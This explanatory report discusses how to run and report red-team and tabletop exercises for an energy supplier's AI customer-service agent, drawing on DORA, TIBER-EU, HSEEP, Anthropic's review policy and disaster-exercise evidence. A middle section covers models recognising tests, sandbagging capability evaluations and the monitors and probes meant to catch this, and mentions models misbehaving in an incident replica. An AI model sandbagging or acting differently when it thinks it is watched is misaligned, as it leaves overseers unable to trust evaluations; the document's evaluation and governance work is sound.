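When the attack success rate changes, the first question is whether luck could explain it. In the supplier's earlier exercises, the rate was 6% in March, 2% in June and 9% in September. Suppose each exercise involved 200 independent attempts and the agent never changed. A gap as large as the one between June and September would then occur about once in 500 times, and a gap as large as the one between March and September about one time in four. The supplier therefore can't say that the agent was worse in September than in March.

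Small improvements are even harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 3% to 1.5%, the supplier would need about 1,500 attempts in each exercise. At January's pace, this would take its five testers more than seven weeks, though an automated attacker could do it overnight.

Even a large change in results means little if the test has changed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cisco researchers tested models with the same software and scoring rules. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 34.1% of single-message attacks succeeded, but only 7.9% of attacks spread over several messages did. If the supplier's testers switched from single messages to conversations, their success rate could fall by three-quarters without any improvement in the agent. In the same tests, turning on the reasoning mode of another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, cut the success rate of multi-message attacks from 88.3%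 to 43.5%.

The supplier already freezes the version it tests and decides beforehand what counts as an attempt. To make its exercises comparable, it should also start each one with the same saved attacks and grade them by the same rules. Its records should include the agent's settings, the hours each tester worked, the software they used, and whether they had attacked the agent before.

If the supplier later changes its grading rules, it can regrade the old logs, which is one reason to keep every conversation in full. It has less control over the testers, because some leave and those who stay get better at attacking this particular agent. Bringing back two of the five testers each year would let the supplier compare the same people's results, though it would have to allow for their experience.

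Fixed tests also eventually stop showing which model is more capable, because every new model passes them. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that frontier models struggled with its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that, by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. A set of saved attacks has the same problem once the agent resists them all. Before retiring an old set, the supplier should run it alongside the new one for at least one exercise, so that it can tell whether a worse result comes from a weaker agent or a harder test.

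The 2025 results also show why a failed capability test is poor evidence of what a model can't do. AISI raised one model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points in two weeks just by improving its instructions and the software around it, so the first score had understated what the model could do.

### Models that recognise a test

A red-team result is useful only if the agent behaves in the exercise as it would with real customers. The AI Security Institute notes that models can sometimes tell a test from real use. The supplier's copy contains many clues, such as made-up customers who all opened their accounts on the same day and a stream of suspicious emails from five people.

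Suppose the agent recognised half of January's 400 attempts as tests and refused all of those. The 12 successes would have come from the other 200, and the success rate with real attackers would be 6% instead of 3%. In the retest, only 150 of the 300 failures would count, which would raise the upper bound from 1% to 2%. If the agent recognised every attempt, the exercise would provide no evidence about real attacks.

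Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The newer models that misbehaved in Anthropic's replica of the Mythos 5 incident had first called the setup a simulation, and might have been more careful with a target they thought was real. The supplier therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that the true rate of misbehavior is higher than the measured rate.

Models can also sandbag capability tests, meaning they deliberately do worse than they could. If a model hid a dangerous ability this way, developers might release it without the safeguards it needed. The AI Security Institute has confirmed that models can sandbag when instructed to, even open-weight models several generations old. As of December 2025, it had not detected any model doing so without instruction.

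That is reassuring only to the extent that AISI would have noticed. It tried monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning, and probes that look for signs of deception in its internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of task difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate on harder tasks. Both lost accuracy on a larger model that was using tools, perhaps because honest mistakes are hard to tell from deliberate ones.

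The supplier can at least remove the obvious clues by giving its made-up customers realistic histories and scattering the attacks among thousands of ordinary enquiries. If the developer lets it read the model's reasoning, it can also search for remarks about being tested and calculate the success rate separately for attempts with and without them. A large difference would suggest that the overall rate is a poor guide to real attacks. A small difference would be weaker evidence that the overall rate is a good guide, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

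## What evidence should reach a governance review?

A governance review should end in a decision, so it should receive the evidence that could change that decision. In December, the energy supplier's risk committee meets to decide what the customer-service agent may do over the coming year. The committee can let the agent continue as it is, restrict it, fund a correction, accept a remaining risk, or combine these options. Each option calls for different evidence.

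| Decision | What the committee needs to know |
|---|---|
| Continue | Whether the tests covered the version now in use, with the powers it now has |
| Restrict | Which function creates the danger, and what customers would lose without it |
| Fund a correction | What causes the weakness, what the correction costs, and which retest would show that it works |
| Accept a risk | What could happen, how likely it is, who would suffer, and when somebody will reconsider |

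Accepting a risk needs the most care. In May the supplier accepted that its engineer would sometimes cut the agent off unnecessarily. That decision was fairly easy because the company would bear much of the consequences itself. If the committee accepts that one attack in a hundred may get a stranger's record, the consequences fall on customers who haven't been asked. Any acceptance should therefore name the person who gave it and state when it expires.

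### What a red-team exercise should deliver

The testers and engineers should give the committee something shorter than 400 conversations, which it can't read, but more detailed than an attack success rate of 3%, which is too little to base a decision on. The example here covers January's exercise and its retest.

| Item | At the energy supplier | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | Chat and email, four forbidden actions; no attacks on the developer's servers, no deceiving of staff | Assuming that somebody has tried to trick the call centre |
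| Version tested | A copy frozen in January, with that month's model, instructions and filter | Applying the result to a model installed in October |
| Effort and access | Five testers, ten working days, 400 attempts, filter on | Giving the same weight to an afternoon's testing |
| Findings by severity | One critical, one high, one medium | Overlooking the critical weakness because only one attempt exploited it |
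| Corrections | Three, each with an owner and a date | Paying for work that engineers have already done |
| Retest results | No successes in 300 attempts, 120 of which repeated old attacks | Taking an engineer's word that a correction works |
| Remaining risk | New attacks on the known weaknesses could still succeed up to 1.7% of the time; other weaknesses may exist | Reading "no successes" as "no risk" |

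Companies will be most tempted to leave out the exclusions, because each one is an admission that something wasn't tested. The supplier was right not to attack the developer's servers without permission, but a thief might do so anyway, so the committee should know that nobody has tested this route.

The testers should describe the remaining risk as an event as well as a percentage. For example, a thief who found a new way to fake the identity check could take one payment history at a time, and the supplier might not notice until a customer complained. A committee can weigh that event against the cost of better monitoring more easily than it can weigh a figure of 1.7%.

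### What a tabletop exercise should deliver

The committee first needs to know a tabletop exercise's objective and result. In the November exercise, the engineer had 15 minutes to order the agent cut off and took 20.

The review should next see the list of attendees, because the result applies only to them. The managers' deputies have never practised, so the 20-minute result may be a poor guide to an incident in August, when half the managers are on holiday.

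The evidence should list each important decision, when it was made, and what prompted it. Without the times, May's exercise would have looked like a success.

Gaps in authority should have their own entry, because often only the committee can close them. An engineer can't give herself the power to shut down a product, and if two departments both believe they own the agent, someone above them has to decide which one does. The gap in November was smaller, and the supplier closed it by specifying how much evidence the engineer needs.

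The package should end with corrective actions, including those from earlier exercises. May's exercise led to three, but November's confirmed only one, that the engineer no longer waits for permission. The rule on restarting the agent is in the plan, but nobody has practised it. The developer's emergency number was due in July and still doesn't exist. Reviewers would not see this delay if the report listed only November's new action.

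### Measures that mislead

The number of exercises held is the easiest figure to collect but, unless it is zero, one of the least useful to the committee. A manager with a target of six a year can meet it most easily by running six short sessions on familiar scenarios.

The percentage of attacks resisted can rise without any change in the agent. In January the agent resisted 388 of 400 attacks, or 97%. Suppose the engineers then rerun 100 saved attacks every night for a month, and the agent resists them all. They could truthfully report that it had resisted 3,388 of 3,400 attacks, or 99.6%, though the extra 3,000 were all reruns. Reports should therefore list results for new attacks separately from results for reruns.

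A fall from ten findings one year to four the next is ambiguous too, since the testers may simply have had fewer days.

Figures on corrective actions can be falsely reassuring because they seem to measure improvement directly. A company that has closed nine actions out of ten can report 90% even if the tenth is the one that would stop a thief. The average repair time has a similar flaw because it usually leaves out unfinished repairs. If engineers fix two weaknesses in two and six days while a third has been open for 200, the average for completed repairs is four days. The age of the oldest serious finding still open would be much harder to make look good.

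### The test for European banks

European financial regulators have already settled many of these questions. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important financial firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. In such a test, red-teamers attack a firm's live systems using the methods of criminals or states that might target it. Regulators can change the interval for a particular firm. Firms must also run simpler tests every year on all systems that support critical functions.

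Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the authority notifies the bank that a test is due. The bank appoints a control team, a small group of its own staff who manage the test and keep it secret from the defenders, known as the blue team. Defenders who knew about the test would probably be more alert than usual. The authority assigns a test manager, who follows the test from start to finish and must agree before the control team tells any defender about it.

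The bank then proposes the scope. It must list every critical function and give a reason for including or excluding each one. Its management body and the authority both approve the list. The supplier could copy this rule with almost no effort. Under that rule, its testers would have had to write down in January why they weren't going to deceive the call-centre staff, and somebody on the committee might have objected.

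Next, an outside intelligence firm studies who might attack the bank and how. The head of the control team picks at least three scenarios, and the testers attack for at least 12 weeks, reporting every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, to test what lies beyond. The testers must report any leg-ups, so readers can see which barriers they got past only with help.

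The paperwork has fixed authors and mostly fixed deadlines.

| Document | Author | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team report | The testers | 4 weeks after the attack ends | Attacks that worked and failed, leg-ups, causes, recommendations |
| Blue-team report | The defenders | 10 weeks after the attack ends | Attack steps they detected, with log entries; their view of the testers' findings |
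| Summary | The bank | 8 weeks after the authority confirms that both reports are complete | Scope, findings, causes, outline of the corrections |
| Correction plan | The bank | The same 8 weeks | For each finding: the cause, the correction and its priority, who is responsible, expected completion, and the risk of doing nothing |
| Attestation | The authority | None set | Dates, scope, length of the attack, whether the bank used its own testers, documents examined |

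The best feature of this design is that the testers and the defenders each write a report. Comparing what the testers did with what the defenders noticed shows how long a real thief could have worked undisturbed. Both sides also replay the attack together within the ten weeks. The supplier has nothing like this yet. Its committee knows that 12 attacks succeeded in January, but not whether any of them set off an alert.

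Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Attestation Guidance* (2025), the authority attests that "the test was conducted in accordance with the requirements". There is no pass mark, so a bank whose testers reached every target could receive the same attestation as a bank that stopped them all. This sensibly removes one reason to make the test easy, but the attestation is easy to misread, because it shows a customer only that a proper test took place.

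According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), if a large bank breaks the rules and doesn't put things right, the ECB can end the test and order a new one, or in exceptional cases withhold the attestation.

An AI company would have to speed this process up. If everyone used all the time allowed, the correction plan would arrive 126 days after the attack ended, plus the time the authority took to check the two reports. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that frontier developers were releasing major models about every 110 days. The plan might concern a model that nobody was using any more by the time the committee read it. The supplier's deadlines of two to fourteen days suit an AI agent better, though a bank can begin its repairs before the plan is due.

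### The American after-action report

The *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (HSEEP) offers a lighter model that suits tabletop exercises. Evaluators reconstruct what happened before they ask why, and senior leaders or their deputies review the draft report. At an after-action meeting, participants try to agree on the findings, the corrective actions, and an owner and deadline for each action. The organisation then tracks the actions until they are complete.

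The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program's *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2020) is a template for reporting the results of an exercise. For each area for improvement, evaluators describe the problem, cite the relevant plan or law and explain the cause. They must not make recommendations there, because corrective actions go in a separate table with an owner, a start date and a completion date. This separation lets a committee accept that a problem exists and still reject the proposed solution.

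Evaluators also rate each capability on a four-step scale, from "performed without challenges" to "unable to be performed". Players must meet the objective to get any of the top three ratings. The supplier's managers cut their delay from 50 minutes in May to 20 in November, but they missed the 15-minute target both times, so they would get the lowest rating in both exercises. The committee should see the times as well as the ratings, because the ratings alone would show no progress.

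The form also lacks a column for whether the correction worked. HSEEP asks organisations to have a system for validating completed actions, but someone who fills in only the form could forget this step. In the manual's example of a good corrective action, a fictional city will hold a seminar because its organisations were confused about their roles in a chemical emergency. The action is specific and has dates, but the city could hold the seminar and leave the organisations just as confused. The supplier should add a column for the retest and call an action closed only when that column contains a result.

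### Who picks the testers and edits the report?

Under DORA, the bank picks and pays its own testers, but the authority can veto them. An outside team needs a manager with at least five years' experience, two more testers with at least two years each, and five references. The European Commission allows exceptions if the bank manages the added risk and records how. The largest banks must always use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but must use outside testers for every third test.

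This is a reasonable compromise, since the bank knows its systems and the authority has no stake in a flattering result. The supplier has no such authority overseeing its tests. If its security lead chooses the testers, he is choosing who will assess his own work, and a firm that hopes to be hired again next January may soften its findings. The risk committee could choose the testers instead, with the security lead advising on skills.

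Editing matters at least as much, because a company can hire excellent testers and then soften their findings. Suppose the security lead thinks January's attachment weakness deserved "medium" rather than "high", because it affected only customers who had moved into somebody else's old home. He may be right. In the European model, he would say so in the defenders' report and leave the testers' report alone, so the committee could read both opinions. HSEEP instead has participants seek consensus on a single text. This works well for agreeing on deadlines, but if the most senior participant caused the delay, the others may agree to describe it more gently.

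The supplier could let its staff correct factual errors in a draft, such as a wrong date, but not remove a finding or lower its severity. Staff would record any disagreement on a separate page. The supplier should also keep the testers' original draft so somebody can check what changed.

### What internal audit adds

An internal audit team could do that checking. Such a team examines how well an organisation governs itself and controls its risks, and reports directly to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. Listed companies and banks commonly have one. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that outside checks on frontier developers cover how a whole company manages its risks, beyond particular models and security certificates.

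Audits can examine the model, the systems around it, or governance, meaning who decides what and on what evidence. Model audits give the most direct view of dangerous abilities, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly. Governance audits are cheaper, and they last longer because a company changes its committees less often than its models. These comparisons seem plausible, but they rest on reasoning rather than measurements. A governance audit could have found in an afternoon that the supplier's plan named no system owner.

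At the supplier, the auditor could pick five corrective actions marked as closed and ask for the retest logs. She could also compare the attacks in the log with the scope the committee approved, and check that every serious finding reached the committee. These checks would show whether the committee can trust the documents it relies on, but not whether the agent is safe.

Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. An insider can see secrets that a company would hesitate to share with a contractor, and outsiders bring rare skills and some independence. An auditor on the payroll is still less independent than an outside one, even with direct access to the board. For a company the size of the supplier, one auditor and a few days of outside help each year would probably be enough.

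### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's rules for outside review of its Risk Reports are among the most detailed that any frontier developer has published. Under its current policy, the company's own experts draft a report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it. They send the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors.

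An outside review is compulsory only when the Trust requests one, or when a report on a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research is redacted so heavily that outside readers can't judge its conclusions.

The reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead, and their organisation must not have a financial stake in Anthropic. Their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic proposes the reviewers, consults the board and needs the Trust's approval. Between them, the reviewers see the whole report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must not reveal trade secrets, but may otherwise publish any criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them.

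When version 3.0 of the policy appeared in February 2026, GovAI objected that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact, with independent review only under narrow conditions. According to the company's version history, Anthropic gave the Trust its powers over reviews two months later, in version 3.2. This partly answers the objection, because someone other than management can now insist on a review, but the policy doesn't oblige the Trust to do so.

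The timing is also a weakness. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, after the chief executive has approved it, so their criticism may arrive when the decision is already in force. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier. The reviewers also comment on Anthropic's evidence and don't have to produce their own, so they could miss that a test was never run unless they thought to ask about it.

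Under the policy, at least 200 employees receive the full report, and Anthropic has to disclose each redaction in the public version. Staff can therefore compare the two and complain, anonymously if they prefer, when the company has hidden something important. This safeguard is easier to carry out than some of the others in the policy and may be among the best. The supplier could do something similar by letting everyone who took part in an exercise read the page that goes to the committee.

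### Candour and disclosure

People who run exercises want participants to be frank, and outsiders want to know the results. These aims conflict because a frank report can help an attacker, a competitor or someone suing the company.

The best argument for keeping test results secret is security. January's log contains 12 working attacks on the supplier's agent, and publishing it before engineers had fixed the weaknesses would have been reckless. The European rules forbid testers to disclose results without permission and require them to delete any passwords they obtained. Test managers can also ask for reports that leave out sensitive information, presumably because an authority that stored every bank's weaknesses would itself be an attractive target for attackers.

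Liability is a more awkward argument. If testers report a flaw in January and it exposes a customer's record in July, the report proves that the supplier knew about the flaw. Some companies therefore have a lawyer commission their tests, hoping that legal privilege will cover the results. Privilege lets clients keep confidential what they tell a lawyer to get legal advice, and in some countries it also covers documents prepared for a lawsuit.

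Legal privilege may not cover a scheduled exercise. The rules vary between countries, but privilege generally protects advice rather than the underlying facts, and a court may regard a test held every January as ordinary business. Privilege can also keep findings from the people who need them. If only the lawyers may circulate the report, the engineers who have to repair the filter may get a vague summary, and the committee may learn only that counsel is aware of the matter.

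A company that tests itself thoroughly creates more evidence against itself than one that never looks, which is somewhat unfair. But leaving a finding out of the report doesn't fix the flaw, and customers are still exposed. A company that corrects what it finds, or records a sensible reason for waiting, should usually be able to defend its records. The liability argument against putting findings in writing is strongest for companies that expect to leave serious ones unfixed, but their committees most need to see those findings in writing.

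Individual candour deserves more protection than the company's reputation. The engineer might not have admitted in May why she waited for permission if she had expected a regulator to see her name beside the remark. To address a related problem, the European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let test managers supervise a bank during its test. The bank can then discuss its weaknesses with someone who isn't also supervising it, though its supervisors still receive the summary and the correction plan.

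The supplier can resolve most of this by writing separate versions for different readers. Engineers get the full log. The committee gets every finding with its severity and cause, but with job titles instead of names and no working attacks. It can ask for the log if it doubts something. The public gets the dates, the scope and the number of overdue corrections. The lawyer gives her advice in a separate memo, which has a better claim to privilege because it contains little besides advice. The supplier can disclose the attack methods once the corrections have passed their retest, unless the same methods would still work on other companies' agents.

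### One page for the risk committee

Before its December meeting, the supplier's committee receives a single page covering both exercises. The internal auditor has checked it against the original reports.

| | Red-team exercise, January, with a retest in February | Tabletop exercise, November |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Can somebody make the agent take one of four forbidden actions? | Will somebody order the agent cut off within 15 minutes? |
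| Who and how long | Five outside testers, two weeks, 400 attempts | Six players, four of them also in May; three hours |
| Result | 12 successes through three weaknesses: one critical, one high, one medium | 20 minutes, down from 50 in May |
| Corrected and checked | All three; no successes in 300 retest attempts | The engineer no longer needs permission |
| Still open | None from January | The developer's emergency number, due in July; the new evidence threshold and the restart rule, which nobody has practised; twenty extra call-centre staff, promised in May but never called in |
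| Not tested | Refunds; October's new model, except with saved attacks, which all failed; tricks on staff | The deputies; the developer's response, because it declined to attend |
| Remaining risk | A thief finds a new weakness in October's model | About five more leaked records than the target allows; no agent for a whole weekend if the developer doesn't answer |

The head of customer service has also asked the committee to let the agent issue refunds of up to $200 from January 1. The security lead reports that the developer will answer emergency calls at any hour for an extra $30,000 a year.

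If the page had shown only that the supplier completed both exercises and blocked 97% of attacks, the committee might well have approved the refunds. But the page also has a row on what nobody has tested, which makes approval hard to justify because a successful refund trick could spread quickly among thieves. The committee makes four decisions.

- The agent may continue with its present powers, because the three corrections passed their retest and the saved attacks fail on October's model.
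- It may not issue refunds until January's red team has attacked that function and any critical or high finding has passed a retest.
- The supplier will pay the $30,000. At present the developer only has to reply within four working hours, so an update that went wrong on a Friday evening could keep the agent off until Monday, and the call centre can handle only a third of its work.
- The committee accepts the extra five minutes until the end of May, when the deputies will practise with the new threshold. The chair signs for this risk.

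The refund decision will delay the head of customer service by about two months, and she objects. The committee records her objection and its reasons. It also asks the security lead to call in the twenty extra staff one evening before the next meeting, and to reconvene the committee at once if a saved attack succeeds or the developer replaces the model again before January.

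## Do exercises improve what organisations do in a real emergency?

There is strong evidence that exercises find weaknesses, mixed evidence that organisations correct them, and very little evidence that people then do better in a real emergency. Advocates of exercises often treat these as a single claim, but an organisation can find a weakness without correcting it, or correct it and still respond no better in an emergency. The energy supplier, for example, could have learned in May that nobody knew who could order a shutdown and still left its plan unchanged.

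Most of the evidence comes from hospitals and public health agencies, which have held exercises for decades and occasionally face the emergency they practised for.

### Exercises find weaknesses

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, so there is little dispute that red-team exercises can find weaknesses. Tabletop exercises and larger simulations also have a good record of finding them. *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 86 studies, about three-quarters of them from the United States. The most often reported benefits to organisations were finding gaps in plans and procedures and having the chance to share lessons.

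Some exercises have predicted a disaster in detail. In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies took part in Hurricane Pam, a week of workshops about a fictional storm that floods New Orleans. According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, the scenario included overcrowded hospitals with failing generators, and hundreds of thousands of people who needed evacuation after the storm. Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later and caused many of the same problems. However, the scenario was a much better guide to the kinds of problem than to their scale. It predicted 67,000 deaths, but Katrina killed fewer than 2,000 people.

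In October 2016 the UK held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe influenza pandemic. Peters, in *Lloyd: Pandemic simulation kept secret from sector*, quotes the final report's finding that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". *The Legacy of the Pandemic Preparedness Regime* notes that two other British exercises, Cygnet in 2016 and Iris in 2018, also revealed gaps.

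The US Department of Health and Human Services ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion between January and August 2019. In the scenario, travellers bring a new influenza virus from China, 110 million Americans fall ill and 586,000 die. The department's October 2019 draft report described shortages of medical supplies and confusion over which federal agency was in charge.

An exercise can only reveal weaknesses that its scenario tests. Many countries' pandemic exercises before 2020 were about influenza, and *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* suggests that this may have left officials less ready for other viruses. The scenarios had the same gaps as the risk assessments they were based on. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) criticises the government for not considering how to prevent a new pathogen from spreading on a pandemic scale, or what damage the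 countermeasures might do. A government board admitted in 2022 that the assessments still lacked a full analysis of measures such as lockdowns, although lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in economic output between February and April 2020. Officials could have repeated the Cygnus exercise every year without learning much about how to close schools for months.

### Many weaknesses stay uncorrected

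Louisiana's planners first asked for federal money for an exercise in August 2000, two years after a hurricane narrowly missed New Orleans. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) didn't fund one until 2004, and the planners had to drop six of their 14 topics to cut costs. One of the six was evacuation before the storm, which witnesses said other studies and plans had already covered.

A follow-up session planned for September 2004 did not take place because FEMA could not find $15,000 for participants' travel. In late July 2005, the planners met to discuss transport and judged that they were less than 10% done with arranging buses. Their timeline required 600 buses and 1,200 drivers to be ready 50 hours before a storm. When Katrina arrived a month later, no level of government had followed through. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before the storm hit.

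The senators concluded that the response to Hurricane Katrina could have been far better if officials had finished the Pam exercise earlier. Their full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, also found that Louisiana should have thought harder about how to fill the gaps in federal funding.

Secrecy was part of the main obstacle to acting on the lessons of Exercise Cygnus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that local government, which would have to carry out much of any response, never received them. It also heard that in June 2020, months into the pandemic, officials counted only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations as complete.

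Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of neglect because its draft report came out about three months before the first American cases of Covid-19, which left too little time to rebuild a national stockpile of masks. It is better evidence that exercises can come too late. But the same problems had appeared in earlier reports from other countries. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews*, an analysis of reports from 2016 to 2019, found poor coordination, weak community engagement and inadequate supplies for infection control, all of which recurred during the pandemic.

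These cases probably make organisations look worse than they are, because inquiries follow disasters and so don't cover the times an organisation acted on a warning and prevented one. The cases show that well-informed organisations can leave serious findings uncorrected for years, but not how often they do.

The value of an exercise depends heavily on whether the organisation corrects the weaknesses it finds. Suppose that an exercise finds 80% of an organisation's serious weaknesses, the organisation corrects 40% of those, and half of the corrections work under pressure. The exercise then leads to the removal of 16% of the serious weaknesses. Finding every weakness would raise this to only 20%, whereas doubling the share that the organisation corrects would raise it to 32%. Such an organisation should spend any additional money on corrections rather than on a more realistic scenario.

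The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's main remedy is publication. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* call on governments to publish a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. The inquiry also recommends a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). Publication would have helped the councils that never saw the lessons of Cygnus, but it would not have funded the buses in Louisiana, where the people responsible already knew they needed them.

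AI developers seem to correct red-team findings much faster, as Anthropic did when it trained a new filter for Claude Fable 5 in June. A developer can change a filter with its own engineers, while the buses needed money and drivers from several governments. AI companies' findings about people and suppliers may take longer to correct, as in the Louisiana case. The energy supplier, for example, was still waiting for its developer's emergency number months after the deadline.

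### What researchers have measured

In a 2017 review of 86 studies, Skryabina and colleagues found good evidence that people know more about emergency procedures and feel more competent and confident right after an exercise. Only a few of the studies looked at later work or real emergencies, so the reviewers could not tell whether the gains lasted or led to a better response.

The evidence has improved little since. In *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness*, Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) screened 2,441 records and found 13 studies that met their criteria. They sorted the outcomes, sometimes several per study, with an extended version of the Kirkpatrick model, a common scale for judging training.

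| What the researchers measured | Studies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Whether participants found the exercise useful or satisfying | 10 |
| What participants learned | 10 |
| How well they performed during the exercise | 8 |
| Whether they behaved differently afterwards | 2 |
| Whether the organisation or its response changed | 3 |

Only one of the 13 studies was a randomised trial. In it, 83 paramedic students in Thailand did a 40-minute exercise and took their last test a week later. Only one study was about a real emergency, the 2017 bombing of the Manchester Arena.

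In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 15 studies for ways to improve exercises rather than for proof that they work. Ten of the studies evaluated a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. In several studies, the people who developed the exercise also drew the lessons from it. Chambers and colleagues call the effect of exercises on responses to real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research.

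Some studies do have comparison groups, particularly in nursing. *Effective Educational Programs for Disaster Preparedness and Management* (Delbene, Mezini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 studies, including one of 74 hospital nurses in Iran. All the nurses attended eight hours of lectures on disasters, and half also took part in a two-hour tabletop exercise about an earthquake. The tabletop group scored higher on knowledge, attitude and performance, and still did a month later. This is encouraging, but the group's two extra hours of training may explain some of the benefit.

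In another study from the same review, teams of doctors, nurses and medical students worked through a simulated disaster with 34 objectives. On the first attempt, at least half of the teams met 23 of them. After watching a video of their performance and discussing it, the teams repeated the same scenario, and at least half met 31. They may have become better at handling disasters in general, or only at handling that scenario. The supplier changed its scenario between May and November for this reason.

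*A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* points out that large emergencies are too rare for researchers to collect many cases and compare them statistically. The evidence is therefore too weak to support confident conclusions. Yet *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, which covers 29 papers, says there is "no doubt" that exercises are an excellent tool, and then calls for more rigorous evaluation of them.

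### The Manchester Arena bombing

The best-documented case of an exercise that helped began in March 2017, when health services in Manchester held two exercises a week apart. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop for 108 people, mostly commanders. In Exercise Socrates, staff distributed and treated 187 simulated casualties in real time. Both used a new draft plan that set in advance how many patients each hospital would take.

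On May 22 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 others needed hospital treatment. Staff decided that night to use the draft plan. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020), one responder said they would not have done so without the confidence they had gained from Exercise Socrates. The ambulance service did not have to phone hospitals to ask which had room. Hospital staff also said patients benefited because Socrates had exposed a problem in the blood supply, which staff fixed in the eight weeks between the exercise and the attack.

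The study's survey is less impressive than these interviews. Skryabina and colleagues compared 36 responders who had taken part in a recent exercise with 50 who had not. Most had responded to the Manchester bombing. Those who had taken part felt better trained, but the two groups gave almost the same ratings to their own performance, the clarity of their roles and their organisation's coordination. The comparison may underestimate the benefit of exercises, because people who had practised guided colleagues who hadn't. But the respondents chose to answer and judged themselves, and nobody compared patients' outcomes, so the study's claim to provide "strong objective evidence" is overstated.

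The results also favour the operations-based exercise, Socrates, over the tabletop, Elsa. Of the 20 respondents who had attended only Socrates, 19 thought it had made a difference to their response, compared with two of the five who had attended only Elsa. Five people are too few for a reliable comparison, and most respondents had worked in operational roles, whereas Elsa was mainly for commanders. Still, Prashanth and colleagues count this as their only tabletop study of a real emergency, even though respondents mostly credited the exercise in which people carried out their jobs.

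Other parts of the response went badly. The public inquiry found that earlier exercises had shown that the police duty officer in charge could become overloaded, and that the force had not solved the problem. It recurred that night, and fire crews took more than two hours to reach the arena. The response to the attack is therefore evidence that exercises can help, but also that the problems they reveal can recur if nobody fixes them.

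Katrina is also a mixed case. FEMA officials consulted the unfinished Pam plans throughout the response. Rescuers used the workshops' idea of taking people quickly to the nearest dry ground and having others move them on to medical centres. The Senate's investigators judged this approach only half successful but concluded that Pam had improved the response overall. In Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006), state and local officials also argued that ideas from the exercise had reduced the damage, although they had an interest in defending their preparations.

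### A randomised study of simulated phishing

Disasters are rare and therefore hard to study, but researchers can study phishing, a common attack in which a criminal sends an email to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails every month and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American health system. The health system had randomly divided its staff into five groups. After clicking a link in a test email, four groups saw different kinds of training page and the fifth saw only an error message.

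On average, the trained groups clicked on the fake messages 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. After adjusting for differences such as which email each person received, their odds of clicking were 9.5% lower (95% confidence interval about 5% to 14%). Training probably had a real effect, but it was tiny compared with the effect of the email itself. A message about the recipient's Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. Having recently completed the yearly security course made no measurable difference.

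One reason is that few people read the advice. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, either because the lesson worked or perhaps because careful people are more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues favour the view that the lesson worked, because people who finished a static page showed no such reduction. But interactive lessons took more effort to finish, so those who finished them may have been unusually careful.

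Ho and colleagues discuss an earlier randomised study of 14,000 employees at another organisation, in which trained staff clicked on phishing links more often than untrained staff. Laboratory studies had found that training worked much better, probably because volunteers pay attention to it.

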